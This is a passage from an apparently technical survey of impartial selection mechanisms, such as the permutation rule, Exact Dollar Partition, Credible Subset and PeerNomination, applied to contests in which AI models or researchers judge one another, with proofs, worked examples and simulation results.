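3. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's tally, the challenger takes over. Its tally is the number of votes it has from everyone earlier in the order, now including the participant it has just replaced.
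4. If the count is lower, the provisional winner stays, with the same tally.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nobody is left. The last provisional winner wins the contest.

The rule is impartial because it counts a participant's votes only after that participant has lost. Participants who have not yet had their turn have no influence on the result. The provisional winner has no influence either, because step 2 leaves out its vote. Once a challenger replaces the provisional winner, the replaced participant can't return, so step 3 can safely count its vote for the challenger.

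Fischer and Klimm proved that the permutation rule has a ratio of 1/2, and *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a shorter proof. Suppose the leader has Δ supporters, *j* of whom come before it in the random order. The leader is equally likely to fall in any position among its supporters, so *j* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to Δ.

When the leader's turn comes, at least *j* − 1 of these votes count, because the rule leaves out at most one, that of the provisional winner. If the leader takes over, its tally becomes *j*. If it fails, the provisional winner's tally must be higher than *j* − 1, since a tie would have gone to the leader, so that tally is at least *j*. Tallies never fall from one step to the next. In both cases, then, the final winner has at least *j* votes, and the average of *j* is

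(0 + 1 + … + Δ)/(Δ + 1) = Δ/2.

The winner therefore has, on average, at least half of the highest vote count. No impartial rule can guarantee more, so the permutation rule is the best possible by this measure.

Fischer and Klimm note that the rule can't process votes anonymously because it takes participants one at a time. This could matter to companies that don't want to reveal how their models rate a competitor's. If participants are divided into a few groups, the rule can process each group's votes together, which gives some privacy but lowers the guarantee.

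### A contest among four models

Suppose models A, C and D vote for B, and B votes for C. B has three votes, C has one, and A and D have none. The table shows how the permutation rule works for two of the possible orders.

| Order | Challenger | Challenger's counted votes | Tally to match | Provisional winner afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | A | 0 | 0 (C) | A, with 0 |
| | B | 1, from C | 0 (A) | B, with 2 |
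| | D | 0 | 2 (B) | B, with 2 |
| B, C, A, D | C | 0 | 0 (B) | C, with 1 |
| | A | 0 | 1 (C) | C, with 1 |
| | D | 0 | 1 (C) | C, with 1 |

In the first order, A's vote for B doesn't count while A is the provisional winner, but it does as soon as B takes over. In the second order, B goes first, before anyone has voted. C ties with B at 0, takes over and then gains B's vote. The three votes for B come after C has taken over, which is too late for B to win.

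B loses only when it is first in the order. It therefore wins in 18 of the 24 possible orders, and C wins in the other six. The average vote count of the winner is

(18/24) × 3 + (6/24) × 1 = 2.5,

which is 83% of the maximum. The two-group split averages only about 1.69 on the same votes.

B's vote decides who wins in the six orders where B loses. If B had voted for A, A would have won in all six. However B votes, it still loses in those six orders and wins in the other 18.

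Even so, a model that every rival supports loses a quarter of the time, which is a serious drawback in a small group. This rate falls as the group grows. When each participant casts one vote, a unanimous favorite loses only if it comes first in the random order, so with 12 models it loses one contest in 12.

### Better guarantees with one vote each

The ratio of 1/2 is a worst case, and it comes from a contest with a single vote. When each participant must vote for at least one other, Fischer and Klimm proved that the permutation rule secures at least 7/12 of the maximum. When each casts exactly one vote, the guarantee rises to 2/3, as Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, showed. It also depends on the leader's vote count. For an even number of votes Δ, it is

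(3Δ + 2)/(4Δ + 4),

or 0.67 for a leader with two votes, 0.70 for one with four and 0.73 for one with ten.

The rule does worst in a large group where the leader has two votes and nearly everyone else has one. Some member almost always comes after its only supporter and has a tally of 1. The leader then has a good chance only if both of its supporters come before it, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the winner usually has one vote. The winner's average number of votes is (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 1 = 4/3, two thirds of the leader's 2.

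In groups of up to five, a much simpler rule does better. It picks a participant at random and names whoever that participant voted for. This is impartial because a participant's chance of winning depends only on how many others voted for it. The ratio is 1/2 + 1/*n*, or 0.83 for three participants and 0.7 for five. In the four-model contest, the average is 2.5, the same as under the permutation rule. The rule works less well in large groups, because a leader with ten votes out of 100 would win only a tenth of the time.

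For groups of six or more, Cembrano and colleagues mixed two rules. They use the permutation rule about 79% of the time, and otherwise a rule that favors a leader who is at least two votes ahead but also gives a chance to a close runner-up who voted for the leader. The mixture guarantees 2105/3147 of the maximum, or about 0.669, so the permutation rule is not the best possible when everyone casts one vote. However, the improvement from 0.667 to 0.669 is too small to justify a more complicated rule.

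There is little room for further progress. Cembrano and colleagues showed that no impartial rule can guarantee more than 76/105, or about 0.724, in every group. That figure comes from groups of seven. The limit is slightly higher in larger groups, about 0.730 for 12 participants, and approaches 3/4 as the group grows. Nobody knows whether any rule reaches these limits.

### When the leader has many votes

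The limits of 1/2 and 3/4 come from contests in which the leader has only one or two votes. Bousquet and colleagues found that when the leader has many votes, the permutation rule secures close to 3/4 of the maximum, even if participants may abstain or vote for as many others as they like.

The rule can't guarantee an average of more than 3/4 of the leader's votes, however many votes the leader has. Suppose a great many rivals each have about half as many votes as the leader. With so many, at least one is almost certain to come after all its supporters and reach its full tally. The leader beats that tally only if more than half of its own supporters come before it, which happens about half the time. Otherwise, the winner has about half as many votes as the leader. The winner's average share of the leader's votes is therefore about 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

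The weakness is the random order, which can put the leader ahead of most of its supporters. Bousquet and colleagues therefore designed a "slicing" rule that uses some of the votes to choose a better order. It first draws a small random sample of participants, who can't win, and uses their votes to estimate everyone else's support. It then divides the other participants into slices by estimated support and goes through the slices from weakest to strongest. By the time it reaches the strongest contenders, most of the others have lost, so their votes can count.

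For any small number ε, the slicing rule guarantees at least 1 − ε of the maximum once the leader has enough votes, and the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the group. But in the proof this number grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸, so guaranteeing a result within 10% of the maximum would require the leader to have on the order of 100 million votes. Bousquet and colleagues didn't try to reduce this number, and the rule may work with far fewer votes, but the proof doesn't support using it for a dozen models. Asking the models more questions wouldn't help, because each model still counts as one participant. In a group of 12, the leader can have at most 11 supporters, however many questions the contest has.

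### How many votes the winner can fall short

The ratio is nearly useless for comparing rules without a lottery, because it is 0 for all of them when participants may abstain. The additive gap, the largest number of votes by which the winner can trail the leader, does distinguish between them.

Suppose each participant casts at most one vote. The simplest rule names the participant with more than half of the possible votes, or nobody if there is no such participant. At most one participant can have a majority, and the rule is impartial because participants cannot change their own vote counts. With 100 participants, the rule names nobody if the leader has exactly 50 votes. Its gap is therefore 50 if we treat naming nobody as choosing a winner with 0 votes.

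A lower threshold would reduce the gap, but then more than one participant could pass it, and each could try to influence which of them wins. Ignoring the votes of everyone above the threshold can fail to prevent this, because *a*'s vote may determine whether *b* is above the threshold, and therefore whether *b*'s vote for *a* counts.

Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, solved this problem with two thresholds. For 100 participants with one vote each, their formulas set the lower threshold at 10 and the upper one at 16. The rule has three steps:

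1. Among the participants whose votes have not yet been deleted, find the one with the most remaining votes in its favor, using a fixed order to break ties. Delete the vote that it cast.
2. Repeat this until every participant with 10 or more remaining votes has had its own vote deleted.
3. Name the participant with the most remaining votes, if it has at least 16. Otherwise name nobody.

A possible winner has at least 16 votes, so the rule always deletes its vote before the final count. Its vote could still matter indirectly, if it pushed another participant above or below the lower threshold and so changed whether that participant's vote counts. The proof shows that such a chain of effects requires a participant at every level from 10 to 16 votes, as well as the possible winner. Together they would need at least

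10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 + 16 + 16 = 107 votes.

A group of 100 can't supply them, even with the small allowance that the proof makes for the changed vote.

A similar count shows that the gap is at most 24, less than half that of the majority rule. At most ten participants can have 10 or more votes, and the leader is one of them, so deletion removes at most nine of the leader's votes. If the rule selects nobody, the leader has at most 15 votes left and so started with at most 24. If it selects someone, the winner is at most nine votes behind the leader.

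For *n* participants with one vote each, Cembrano and colleagues proved a gap of at most √(8*n*). This bound is lower than the majority rule's *n*/2 only in groups of more than 32, so with 12 models the majority rule is just as good and much easier to explain. The best possible gap is unknown, but no impartial rule without a lottery can guarantee a gap below 3 in groups of every size.

The guarantee weakens as participants cast more votes, because more participants can pass the thresholds. If each may cast up to about *n*^κ votes, with κ between 0 and 1, the gap grows in proportion to *n*^((1+κ)/2). It therefore grows as √*n* when the vote limit is a fixed number, as *n*^(3/4) when the limit is about √*n*, and as *n* when there is no limit. For a group of 100, well-chosen thresholds give a gap of roughly 35 with two votes each, 55 with five and 80 with ten.

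If participants can vote for any number of others, the guarantee is worthless, because the leader can have at most *n* − 1 votes and even a rule that never names anyone has a gap of at most *n* − 1. Cembrano and colleagues proved that no impartial rule without a lottery can guarantee a smaller gap. For every such rule, there is a contest in which one participant gets a vote from each of the others, but the rule names either nobody or someone with no votes. A developer who wants to avoid lotteries should therefore ask each model to name a single favorite rather than approve every answer it likes.

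Lotteries help more when votes are unlimited. Caragiannis and colleagues draw a random sample of participants as jurors, exclude them from winning, and choose as winner the participant with the most votes from the jurors. The jury has to be large, about 57 draws for a group of 100. The gap grows more slowly than *n*, in proportion to *n*^(2/3) × (ln *n*)^(1/3).

When each participant has one vote, the jurors have a different role. The participants they nominate become finalists, and the finalist with the most votes from all non-finalists wins. The jury then needs only about √*n* members, because each juror adds at most one finalist and so removes at most one vote from the leader's count. This gap also grows in proportion to √*n*, a rate that iterated deletion later matched without a lottery.

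### Objections to lotteries

A guarantee about averages gives little assurance to a developer who holds only one contest. In the four-model example, C sometimes beats B even though all three of B's rivals preferred B, and a company whose model loses this way may suspect that the organizer rigged the draw. No refinement of the lottery fully removes the problem, because Cembrano and colleagues' impossibility proof also covers lotteries. With unlimited votes, for every impartial rule there is some contest with a unanimous favorite in which the rule has some chance of naming nobody or someone with no votes.

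Suspicion of rigging is easier to address. Alon and colleagues point out that their partition rules remain impartial even when participants know the draw, because no participant can gain by changing its votes, however the groups are divided. The same is true of the permutation rule for every order. An organizer can therefore make the draw in public before any model votes, so nobody has to trust a secret random number.

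The developer doesn't need a lottery if the prize can be divided. Fischer and Klimm note that once a rule uses probabilities, divisible and indivisible prizes can be treated the same way. If the prize is a training budget or a stream of user requests, the developer can use the probabilities as shares, giving B three quarters of the prize and C one quarter. Luck also matters less when the same models compete many times, for example to supply the answer to each of 1,000 questions, provided the developer draws a new order for each question.

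Running the permutation rule thousands of times on the same votes and naming the model that wins most often would remove the luck, but also the impartiality. Suppose that *a* and *b* vote for each other, while a third model, *c*, doesn't vote. Then *a* and *b* each win half of the runs. If the tie-break favors *a*, *b* can win by withdrawing its vote, which leaves its own share of the runs at one half but lowers *a*'s to one third. An impartial rule prevents a model's votes from changing its own probability of winning, but not its rivals' probabilities, so choosing the winner by comparing those probabilities again lets a model's vote affect whether it wins. Repeating the draw until the result looks reasonable has the same flaw if the votes influence what counts as reasonable.

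### Objections to contests without a winner

The majority rule and iterated deletion avoid lotteries but sometimes choose no winner, which is inconvenient if a developer has to deploy a model. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Optimal Impartial Correspondences*, argue that many real prizes are flexible in this way, and that some are awarded only if the candidates warrant it. Olckers and Walsh likewise call flexibility in the number of prizes crucial to the design of impartial rules. A flexible rule can also add a second winner when the result is close, or use an outside forecast of who will lead, which Cembrano and colleagues studied as a way to improve the guarantees.

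Iterated deletion also ends without a winner only when support is spread thinly. In the group of 100, it always produces a winner if the leader has 25 or more votes. If the contest is meant to replace a model already in use, a result without a winner can be taken to mean that no challenger has enough support, so the old model stays.

If no model wins, the developer's fallback must not depend on the votes. If the developer then names the model with the most votes, a model that is about to lose under the impartial rule can gain by voting so that nobody wins. The developer can safely use a fallback fixed in advance, such as an outside judge or a model that doesn't take part in the vote.

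If the winner has to be a participant, the default from Holzman and Moulin's majority rule offers a general way to fix rules that sometimes name nobody. In the version that Cembrano and colleagues use, the organizer picks a default participant at random, removes its votes and applies the rule to the remaining votes. If the rule names nobody, the default participant wins. It can't have caused this outcome, because its votes weren't counted. But this method brings back the lottery, and the default participant may win without any votes. Fixing the default in advance avoids the lottery but gives the same participant an advantage in every close contest.

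## Choosing several winners and the cost in accuracy

Many contests have more than one winner. A developer may want the best three of 12 models, and a research funder may have money for 30 of 130 proposals. For a contest with *k* places, the approximation ratio compares the winners' combined vote count with that of the *k* most-supported participants. Impartial rules can get closer to the maximum with several winners than with one. They still pass over some good candidates, and simulations and data from conference reviewing indicate roughly how many.

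### Why more places make the problem easier

When two participants vote for each other and there is one place, one of them has to lose, which limits every impartial rule to a ratio of 1/2. With *k* places, the same problem requires *k* + 1 participants, only one of whom has to lose. Alon and colleagues consider *k* + 1 participants in a circle, each voting for the next. At least one of them has a chance of at most *k*/(*k* + 1) of being selected, and under an impartial rule that chance stays the same if it withdraws its vote. After the withdrawal, it is one of only *k* participants with any votes, so an ideal rule would always select it. The ratio can therefore be at most 1 − 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is 1/2 for one place and about 0.99 for ten.

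The rule for several winners extends the two-group split. It divides the participants into groups at random, gives each group an equal share of the *k* places, and fills them with the members who have the most votes from other groups. With two groups, the ratio is at least 1/4 for any *k*. With about ∛*k* groups, or ten groups for 1,000 places, it approaches 1 as *k* grows. Using more groups wastes fewer votes, since with ten groups only about a tenth of the votes fall inside a group. But equal shares work well only if each group contains its share of strong candidates, and a random division reliably achieves that only when there are many places.

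The guarantees for a handful of places are weaker. Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm (2017), in *Impartial Selection and the Power of Up to Two Choices*, use *k* groups with one winner each and also count some votes from within a group, in the manner of the permutation rule. This secures at least

*k*/(*k* + 1) × (1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k*+1)),

or 0.58 for two places and 0.62 for ten. They also lowered the upper limit to (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which is 0.92 for ten places. Nobody knows where between 0.62 and 0.92 the best rule lies.

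Without a lottery, extra places don't help if the rule has to fill every place. Alon and colleagues proved that the ratio is then 0 for every *k* smaller than the size of the group. This is surprising when *k* is one less than the size of the group, because the rule rejects only one participant and only has to avoid rejecting someone who has all the votes.

The proof relies on odd and even numbers. Suppose a rule must pick exactly two of A, B and C. When nobody votes, one of them loses, say C. Now consider the four contests in which A and B each either vote for C or abstain, and C abstains. C must win the three in which it receives a vote, since otherwise both winners would have no votes. A's own vote can't affect whether A wins, so A wins either both or neither of any two contests that differ only in A's vote. A therefore wins an even number of times, and by the same reasoning so does B.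 Adding C's three wins gives an odd total, but four contests with two winners each must give a total of eight.

### Leaving a place empty

The proof fails if the rule is allowed to name fewer than *k* winners. Cembrano and colleagues give the example of the Fields Medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians every four years.

Bjelde and colleagues use this freedom in a rule that selects up to two winners without a lottery. It puts the participants in a fixed order and runs the permutation rule once from left to right and once from right to left. The first winner has at least as many votes from its left as the leader has, and the second has at least as many from its right. Together the winners have at least as many votes as the leader, which is at least half of what the top two have. If both runs produce the same winner, the rule selects only that one. In the earlier four-model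 contest, where B has three votes and C has one, the permutation rule fails to select B in a quarter of the random orders. The two-way version selects B in every order, sometimes together with another model.

The two runs are impartial together because each is impartial by itself. Filling the empty place by running a rule again until it produces a new winner can break this impartiality. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* shows this with a raffle in which each participant's chance of winning a draw is its share of the points. A participant can't change its own share, but it can give its points to a strong rival. If the rival wins the first draw and drops out, the participant has a larger share of the remaining points.

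When each participant has one vote, a flexible rule can do much better than a ratio of 1/2 would imply. Plurality with runners-up selects everyone who would have the most votes, alone or tied, if their own vote were deleted. Every winner is then at most one vote behind the leader. In a voting circle this makes everyone a winner, but Tamura and Ohseto found a version that never selects more than two. Cembrano and colleagues extended the result by showing that when participants have up to *d* votes each, a rule with at most *d* + 1 winners can keep every winner within one vote of the leader.

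These rules count votes, whereas AI judges often give scores. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) presents the first rule for scores that has a guarantee without using a lottery. The rule forms *k* small sets of candidates and puts each participant in two of them, never with the same rival twice, so a rival's score that doesn't count in one set can count in the other. With 12 models and up to eight winners, it guarantees a third of the maximum, which is low for a rule that may select two thirds of the group.

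### Exact Dollar Partition

The rules above assume that everyone judges everyone, which is impractical for large groups. The US National Science Foundation's trial of review by applicants, for example, had 131 proposals. Three rules from this line of research are practical enough for such a contest. In each, a participant reviews *m* others and receives *m* reviews.

Exact Dollar Partition, from *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, takes its name from the problem of dividing a dollar. It works as follows:

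1. Divide the participants into groups of nearly equal size.
2. Have each participant score *m* others, all from outside its own group, and rescale its scores so that they add up to 1. If a participant submits nothing, give each of its *m* candidates 1/*m*.
3. Add up the points that each group's members received, divide by the number of participants and multiply by *k*. This is the group's quota of places.
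4. Round the quotas up or down by lottery, so that exactly *k* places are filled and each group gets its quota on average.
5. Give each group's places to its highest-scoring members.

In the paper's example, eight participants in four groups compete for five places, and each reviews two others.

| Group | Members' points | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.98, B 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 2 | C 1.45, D 0.50 | 1.22 |
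| 3 | E 0.55, F 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 4 | G 0.84, H 1.64 | 1.55 |

Each group gets one place, and the lottery decides which group gets the fifth. A, C, F and H always win. B has the next-highest score but wins only 22% of the time, while G wins 55% of the time because it shares a group with H, whose high score raises the group's quota.

The rule is impartial because each participant gives out exactly one point, all of it to other groups. A participant can shift places between those groups, but it can't change its own group's quota or its rank within the group. The lottery keeps the rule impartial because a group's chance of an extra place depends only on its own quota. For the same reasons, the rule stays impartial when several members of one group coordinate their scores.

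Exact Dollar Partition always selects the required number of winners. Its advantage over a rule with equal shares is clearest when one group has no strong candidates. In the paper's example, 18 participants in three groups of six compete for six places. The six candidates with the strongest support from outside judges are four members of the first group and two of the second, and nobody supports the third group. Equal shares would still give the third group two places, whereas Exact Dollar Partition selects those six.

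### Credible Subset

Kurokawa and colleagues designed Credible Subset for the same setting, but without groups. Participants score the proposals assigned to them, and the rule then proceeds in three steps:

1. Find the *k* proposals with the highest total scores.
2. Add every participant who would have made the top *k* by giving zero to everyone it reviewed. There are at most *m* of these. Call the enlarged set *S*.
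3. With probability |*S*|/(*k* + *m*), where |*S*| is the number of members of *S*, select *k* of them at random. Otherwise select nobody.

The second step includes anyone who could have gained by marking others down, so there is no need to do it. The third step stops participants from gaining by making *S* smaller. A member of *S* wins with probability

|*S*|/(*k* + *m*) × *k*/|*S*| = *k*/(*k* + *m*),

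in which the size of *S* cancels out.

Since each of the top *k* has this chance, the rule achieves at least *k*/(*k* + *m*) of the plain top *k*'s total score. Kurokawa and colleagues proved that no impartial rule can guarantee noticeably more when the group is very large and *k* = *m*². The guaranteed share is high for a big conference. The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI accepted 413 papers in 2013 with fewer than ten reviews per committee member, so its share would have been over 97%. For a grant program with 26 places and seven reviews each, the share would be 79%, and the program would fund nobody up to 21% of the time.

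In a small group, the rule can do worse than a lottery that ignores the scores. If 12 models all judge each other and there are three places, each of the top three wins with probability 3/14, or 21%, compared with 25% in the lottery. Additional reviews lower the rule's probability further, because *m* is in the denominator.

Kurokawa and colleagues note that instead of sometimes selecting nobody, the rule can select fewer than *k* winners more often, provided each member of *S* keeps the same chance of being selected. They also suggest that a funder could ignore the empty outcome and always pick *k* members of *S*. A participant could then gain slightly by keeping others out of *S*, so the rule would be only nearly impartial. A developer that trains models over many rounds should be wary of this, since training can reinforce even a small advantage.

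### PeerNomination

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) uses neither groups nor an all-or-nothing lottery. Each participant ranks the *m* others it reviews. If 30 of 120 participants are to win, a reviewer with nine candidates should expect a quarter of them, or 2.25, to deserve a place. It therefore nominates its top two and nominates the third with probability 0.25. In general, this quota is *km*/*n* for *k* winners among *n* participants. A participant wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it, which in this example means at least five of its nine reviewers.

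A participant's ranking affects only the candidates it reviews, and the rule never compares one candidate's nominations with another's. Marking down a rival may keep the rival from winning, but it doesn't open a place for anyone else. This makes the rule impartial, but it also makes the number of winners vary.

With 130 participants, nine accurate reviews each and a target of 30, PeerNomination selects slightly more than 27 on average. Mattei and colleagues correct this by raising the quota by 0.13. The organizer has to set this increase before seeing the reviews. If the organizer adjusted the quota afterwards to get exactly 30 winners, a participant could help itself win by keeping others from winning, because the quota would then rise.

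The number of winners becomes unpredictable when judges disagree. Mattei and colleagues give an example in which three participants compete for one place and their preferences form a cycle, so each is ranked first once and last once. Each participant then wins independently with probability 2/3, so the rule selects exactly one winner only 22% of the time, everyone 30% and nobody about 4%.

Results are more stable when 12 models all judge each other. For three places, the quota is 2.75 and a winner needs six of 11 nominations. If the models agree completely on the order, the top two always win, the third wins 99% of the time, and no other model wins. If they disagree, the number of winners can range from zero to six.

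### How many good candidates the rules miss

Researchers have compared these rules with Vanilla, the plain method of taking the *k* highest totals. Vanilla is not impartial, so judges could manipulate it, but in the simulations all judges report honestly. The comparison therefore shows the accuracy lost by requiring impartiality, but not the benefit of preventing manipulation.

The simulations of Exact Dollar Partition are modeled on the National Science Foundation's trial. They use 130 participants, 15 to 35 places, 5 to 15 reviews per participant and 1,000 simulated contests for each setting. The participants have one true order of merit, and each judge sees a noisy copy of it. The noise follows a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A parameter sets the amount of noise, from 0 (no errors) to 1 (a random order).

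With 30 places, four groups and noise of 0.5, Exact Dollar Partition selected on average about one more participant from outside the true top 30 than Vanilla, a loss of about 3 percentage points. In the worst cases it selected two more, a loss of 7 points. A partition rule with equal shares lost about one more good candidate than Exact Dollar Partition. Credible Subset did about as well as Vanilla when it selected anyone, but it sometimes selected no one, which made its average much lower.

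Mattei and colleagues reused the setup with 120 participants and 5 to 11 reviews each. PeerNomination recovered more of the true top *k* than Exact Dollar Partition, except with five reviews, and came close to Vanilla with nine. It usually selected too many participants, by less than one on average, but its lead remained when Exact Dollar Partition could select just as many in every contest. Increasing the number of groups from two to ten reduced the partition rules' accuracy by 3% to 4% but didn't affect PeerNomination, which has no groups.

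Even accurate judges miss good candidates when each sees only a few. Mattei and colleagues calculated that with 120 participants, 25 places and eight error-free reviews per participant, PeerNomination can find about 80% of the true top 25 while selecting almost nobody else. Most of those it misses are close to the cut-off, where the result depends on whom a candidate happens to be compared with.

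The judges in these simulations are much more accurate than real ones appear to be. With 130 participants, noise of 0.5 misorders only about 1.5% of all pairs. Both teams found that noise made little difference until it was close to the maximum, around 0.95, which misorders about 22% of pairs. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, fitted a model to two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the noise they found implies that one reviewer misorders about 32% of random pairs. The simulated losses of one or two places in 30 may therefore not apply to conference review.

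*Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2021) extends PeerNomination to unreliable judges. It weights each judge by its estimated reliability, computing the weights so that the rule remains impartial. In simulations the weights made the selection more accurate. This is useful for AI judges, which differ a lot in ability, though it can't help if the judges that seem reliable are the ones that share a mistake.

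### Matching the votes and finding the best

The approximation ratio measures a rule's worst case in votes, whereas the simulations measure how many of the truly best candidates it finds in typical contests. The two measures can give very different results. The explicit guarantee from Bjelde and colleagues is only 0.63 for 30 places, yet in typical contests a similar partition rule misses only one or two more good candidates than Vanilla does.

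A low ratio may come from contests that hardly ever happen, such as one in which all the votes fall inside one group. Votes near the cut-off also carry little information about quality. In the eight-participant example, A has 0.98 points and B has 0.97, each from two reviews, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers expected quality. Kurokawa and colleagues similarly defend their random choice from a slightly enlarged set because strong proposals are hard to tell apart.

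A high ratio helps little if the votes are poor. In both NeurIPS experiments, two committees reviewed the same papers independently, and the second rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. In the model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these results, a plain ranking based on three reviews per paper identifies only 63% of the papers that belong in the top quarter, so an impartial rule that copied this ranking perfectly would still miss 37% of them. With eight reviews instead of three, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 90% of the time, up from 74%. When judges are noisy, more judgments may therefore help more than a better selection rule.

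Adding more judgments doesn't remove errors that all judges share. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the NeurIPS experiments measured how far reviewers agree, not whether they are right, so their model counts any taste common to all reviewers as quality. The same problem affects evidence from the ALMA observatory, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed the same broad trends as those of expert panels and varied about as much as panel members' initial scores. This suggests that competitors can judge as consistently as outsiders, but both groups may make the same mistakes. ALMA also began to hide names when it introduced the new system, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

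A developer can partly check how well AI models judge by including questions with known answers. If the models' votes select wrong answers to those questions, the developer has to improve the judges, because no selection rule can make up for poor judging.

### When a split removes the best-qualified judges

Partition rules have a further drawback when judges differ in what they know. A paper on cryptography may have only two suitable reviewers among the authors, and a split can put both in the same group as the paper's author, so neither can review it. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss using a score between 0 and 1 for how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper. Conferences usually assign reviewers to maximize the sum of these scores. Dhull and colleagues calculate how much of that sum remains when authors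 can review only papers from the other half of a two-way split.

Splitting authors at random into two groups that review each other's papers keeps, on average, at least half of the reviewer expertise available without a split. A carefully chosen split can guarantee more, but no method of splitting can guarantee more than (*m* + 1)/(2*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of reviews per paper. This limit is 2/3 for one review and 4/7 for three. The one-review limit comes from groups of three authors where the first is the only expert on the second's paper, the second on the third's, and the third on the first's. Any two-way split puts at least two of them on the same side, so at least one paper loses its only expert.

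The loss was smaller on real conference data. Dhull and colleagues tested their methods on 883 papers from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference, with one author matched to each paper. A random split lost less than 20% of the total match. A method that finds chains of reviewers and separates neighbors lost less than 1% with one review per paper. When they used the conference's full list of authors, many of whom had several papers, the loss was 11.7%, compared with 16.8% for a random split. Excluding the 53 reviewers with more than three papers, who had tied many papers together, reduced the 11.7% loss to 8.9%. The two halves had similar scores and acceptance rates, so the chosen splits didn't noticeably favor either half.

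More groups can eliminate the loss. With *m* reviews per paper, each author is linked to at most 2*m* others, the *m* whose papers they review and the *m* who review theirs. That means 2*m* + 1 colors are always enough to give linked authors different colors. If each color forms a group, every paper keeps its ideal reviewers. But with three reviews per paper, this requires seven groups, and the organizer has to choose winners separately in each, which makes the results less reliable.

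The match scores only estimate expertise, and a better match doesn't guarantee a better review. Still, a developer who splits models into groups faces the same risk. If only two models in a contest can reliably check proofs, they should not be in the same group, because models can't judge members of their own group and none of that group's proofs would have a competent judge.

### Splitting twelve models into groups

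When 12 models all judge each other, each answer has 11 judges besides its author. If the developer splits the models into three groups of four and counts only judgments from other groups, each answer has eight. If the judges' errors are independent, the standard error of an average, which measures how much it varies by chance, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges. Going from 11 judges to eight therefore raises the standard error by about 17%, since √(11/8) ≈ 1.17.

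However, AI judges often make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over *N* judges is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*. The table compares different splits with the full set of 11 judges.

| Groups | Outside judges per answer | Rise in standard error, independent errors | Rise in standard error, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 6 | 6 | 35% | 7% |
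| 3 groups of 4 | 8 | 17% | 3% |
| 4 groups of 3 | 9 | 11% | 2% |
| 6 groups of 2 | 10 | 5% | 1% |

When judges' errors are correlated, a split reduces accuracy less, but only because the missing judges would have added little. If one judge's error is typically 1 point, averaging 11 judges with independent errors reduces it to 0.30 points, while averaging 11 judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.60.

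Picking one winner per group often reduces accuracy more than the smaller panels do. Suppose the developer wants three winners and takes the best model from each of three groups of four. If the groups are random, the true top three are in different groups only 29% of the time. Even with perfect judges, the rule finds an average of 2.24 of the top three, or 75%. Adding questions or improving the judges doesn't reduce this loss.

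Flexible quotas have limited benefit with so few models. Suppose the top three models are all in one group. Under Exact Dollar Partition, that group's four members must give their points to others, so the group can receive at most eight of the 12 points and two of the three places, and at least one of the top three always loses. If each judge ranks the eight outsiders and awards 8 points for first place down to 1 for last, before rescaling, the group's quota is at most 1.44 even when all judges agree, so usually two of the top three lose.

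The opposite problem arises when a group has one outstanding model and three weak ones. If the eight outside judges each give three quarters of their points to the outstanding model and none to its groupmates, the group's quota is 1.5. Half of the time, the group gets two places, and a weak model takes one that should have gone to a better model in another group.

Uneven groups also distort the judging. If the models that give the best answers are also the best judges, and most of them are in one group, the weaker models in the other groups have to choose between the strongest candidates. Scores are also hard to compare between groups, because one group's panel may be stricter than another's. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same total removes differences in strictness, but it also hides whether a judge saw eight excellent answers or eight poor ones.

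A developer can reduce these losses by balancing the groups, but must not use the contest's own votes, because a model could then influence which rivals end up in its group. Results from earlier tests that the models didn't judge are safe to use. Balance may conflict with other aims, such as putting related models in the same group so that they can't vote for each other. For a contest as small as 12 models, PeerNomination avoids most of these problems because it needs no groups and all 11 other models can judge each one, as long as the developer can accept two or four winners instead of three.

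## Adding a forecast from a judge outside the group

The selection rules described so far use only the participants' votes. A developer usually has other information, such as the models' results on earlier tests or the opinion of an AI judge that isn't competing. A rule can use this information and remain impartial, provided the votes don't influence the information. The benefit depends on how reliable the information is and on what the rule does when the information is wrong.

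### Knowing in advance how participants tend to vote

In *Impartial selection with prior information*, Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2021) assumed that voters decide independently and that the organizer knows how likely each voter is to support each set of candidates. They looked for rules that don't use a lottery and measured the additive gap, which is the number of votes by which the winner trails the candidate with the most votes, averaged over the random votes.

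The simplest rule ignores the actual votes and picks the participant with the highest expected vote count. This works fairly well because a sum of many independent votes is rarely far from its expected value. In a group of 101, the average gap is less than 25 votes.

A second rule, approval voting with default, also uses the votes. The participant with the highest expected count becomes the default. The rule compares the other participants in pairs, ignoring the votes of both members of the pair and of the default, and then compares each of them with the default in the same way. Anyone who beats everyone else wins, and otherwise the default wins. If every voter is equally likely to support a given candidate, the average gap grows no faster than (ln *n*)², where *n* is the size of the group. However, the proven bound is about 100 million times (ln *n*)², so it is of little use for a contest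 among a dozen models.

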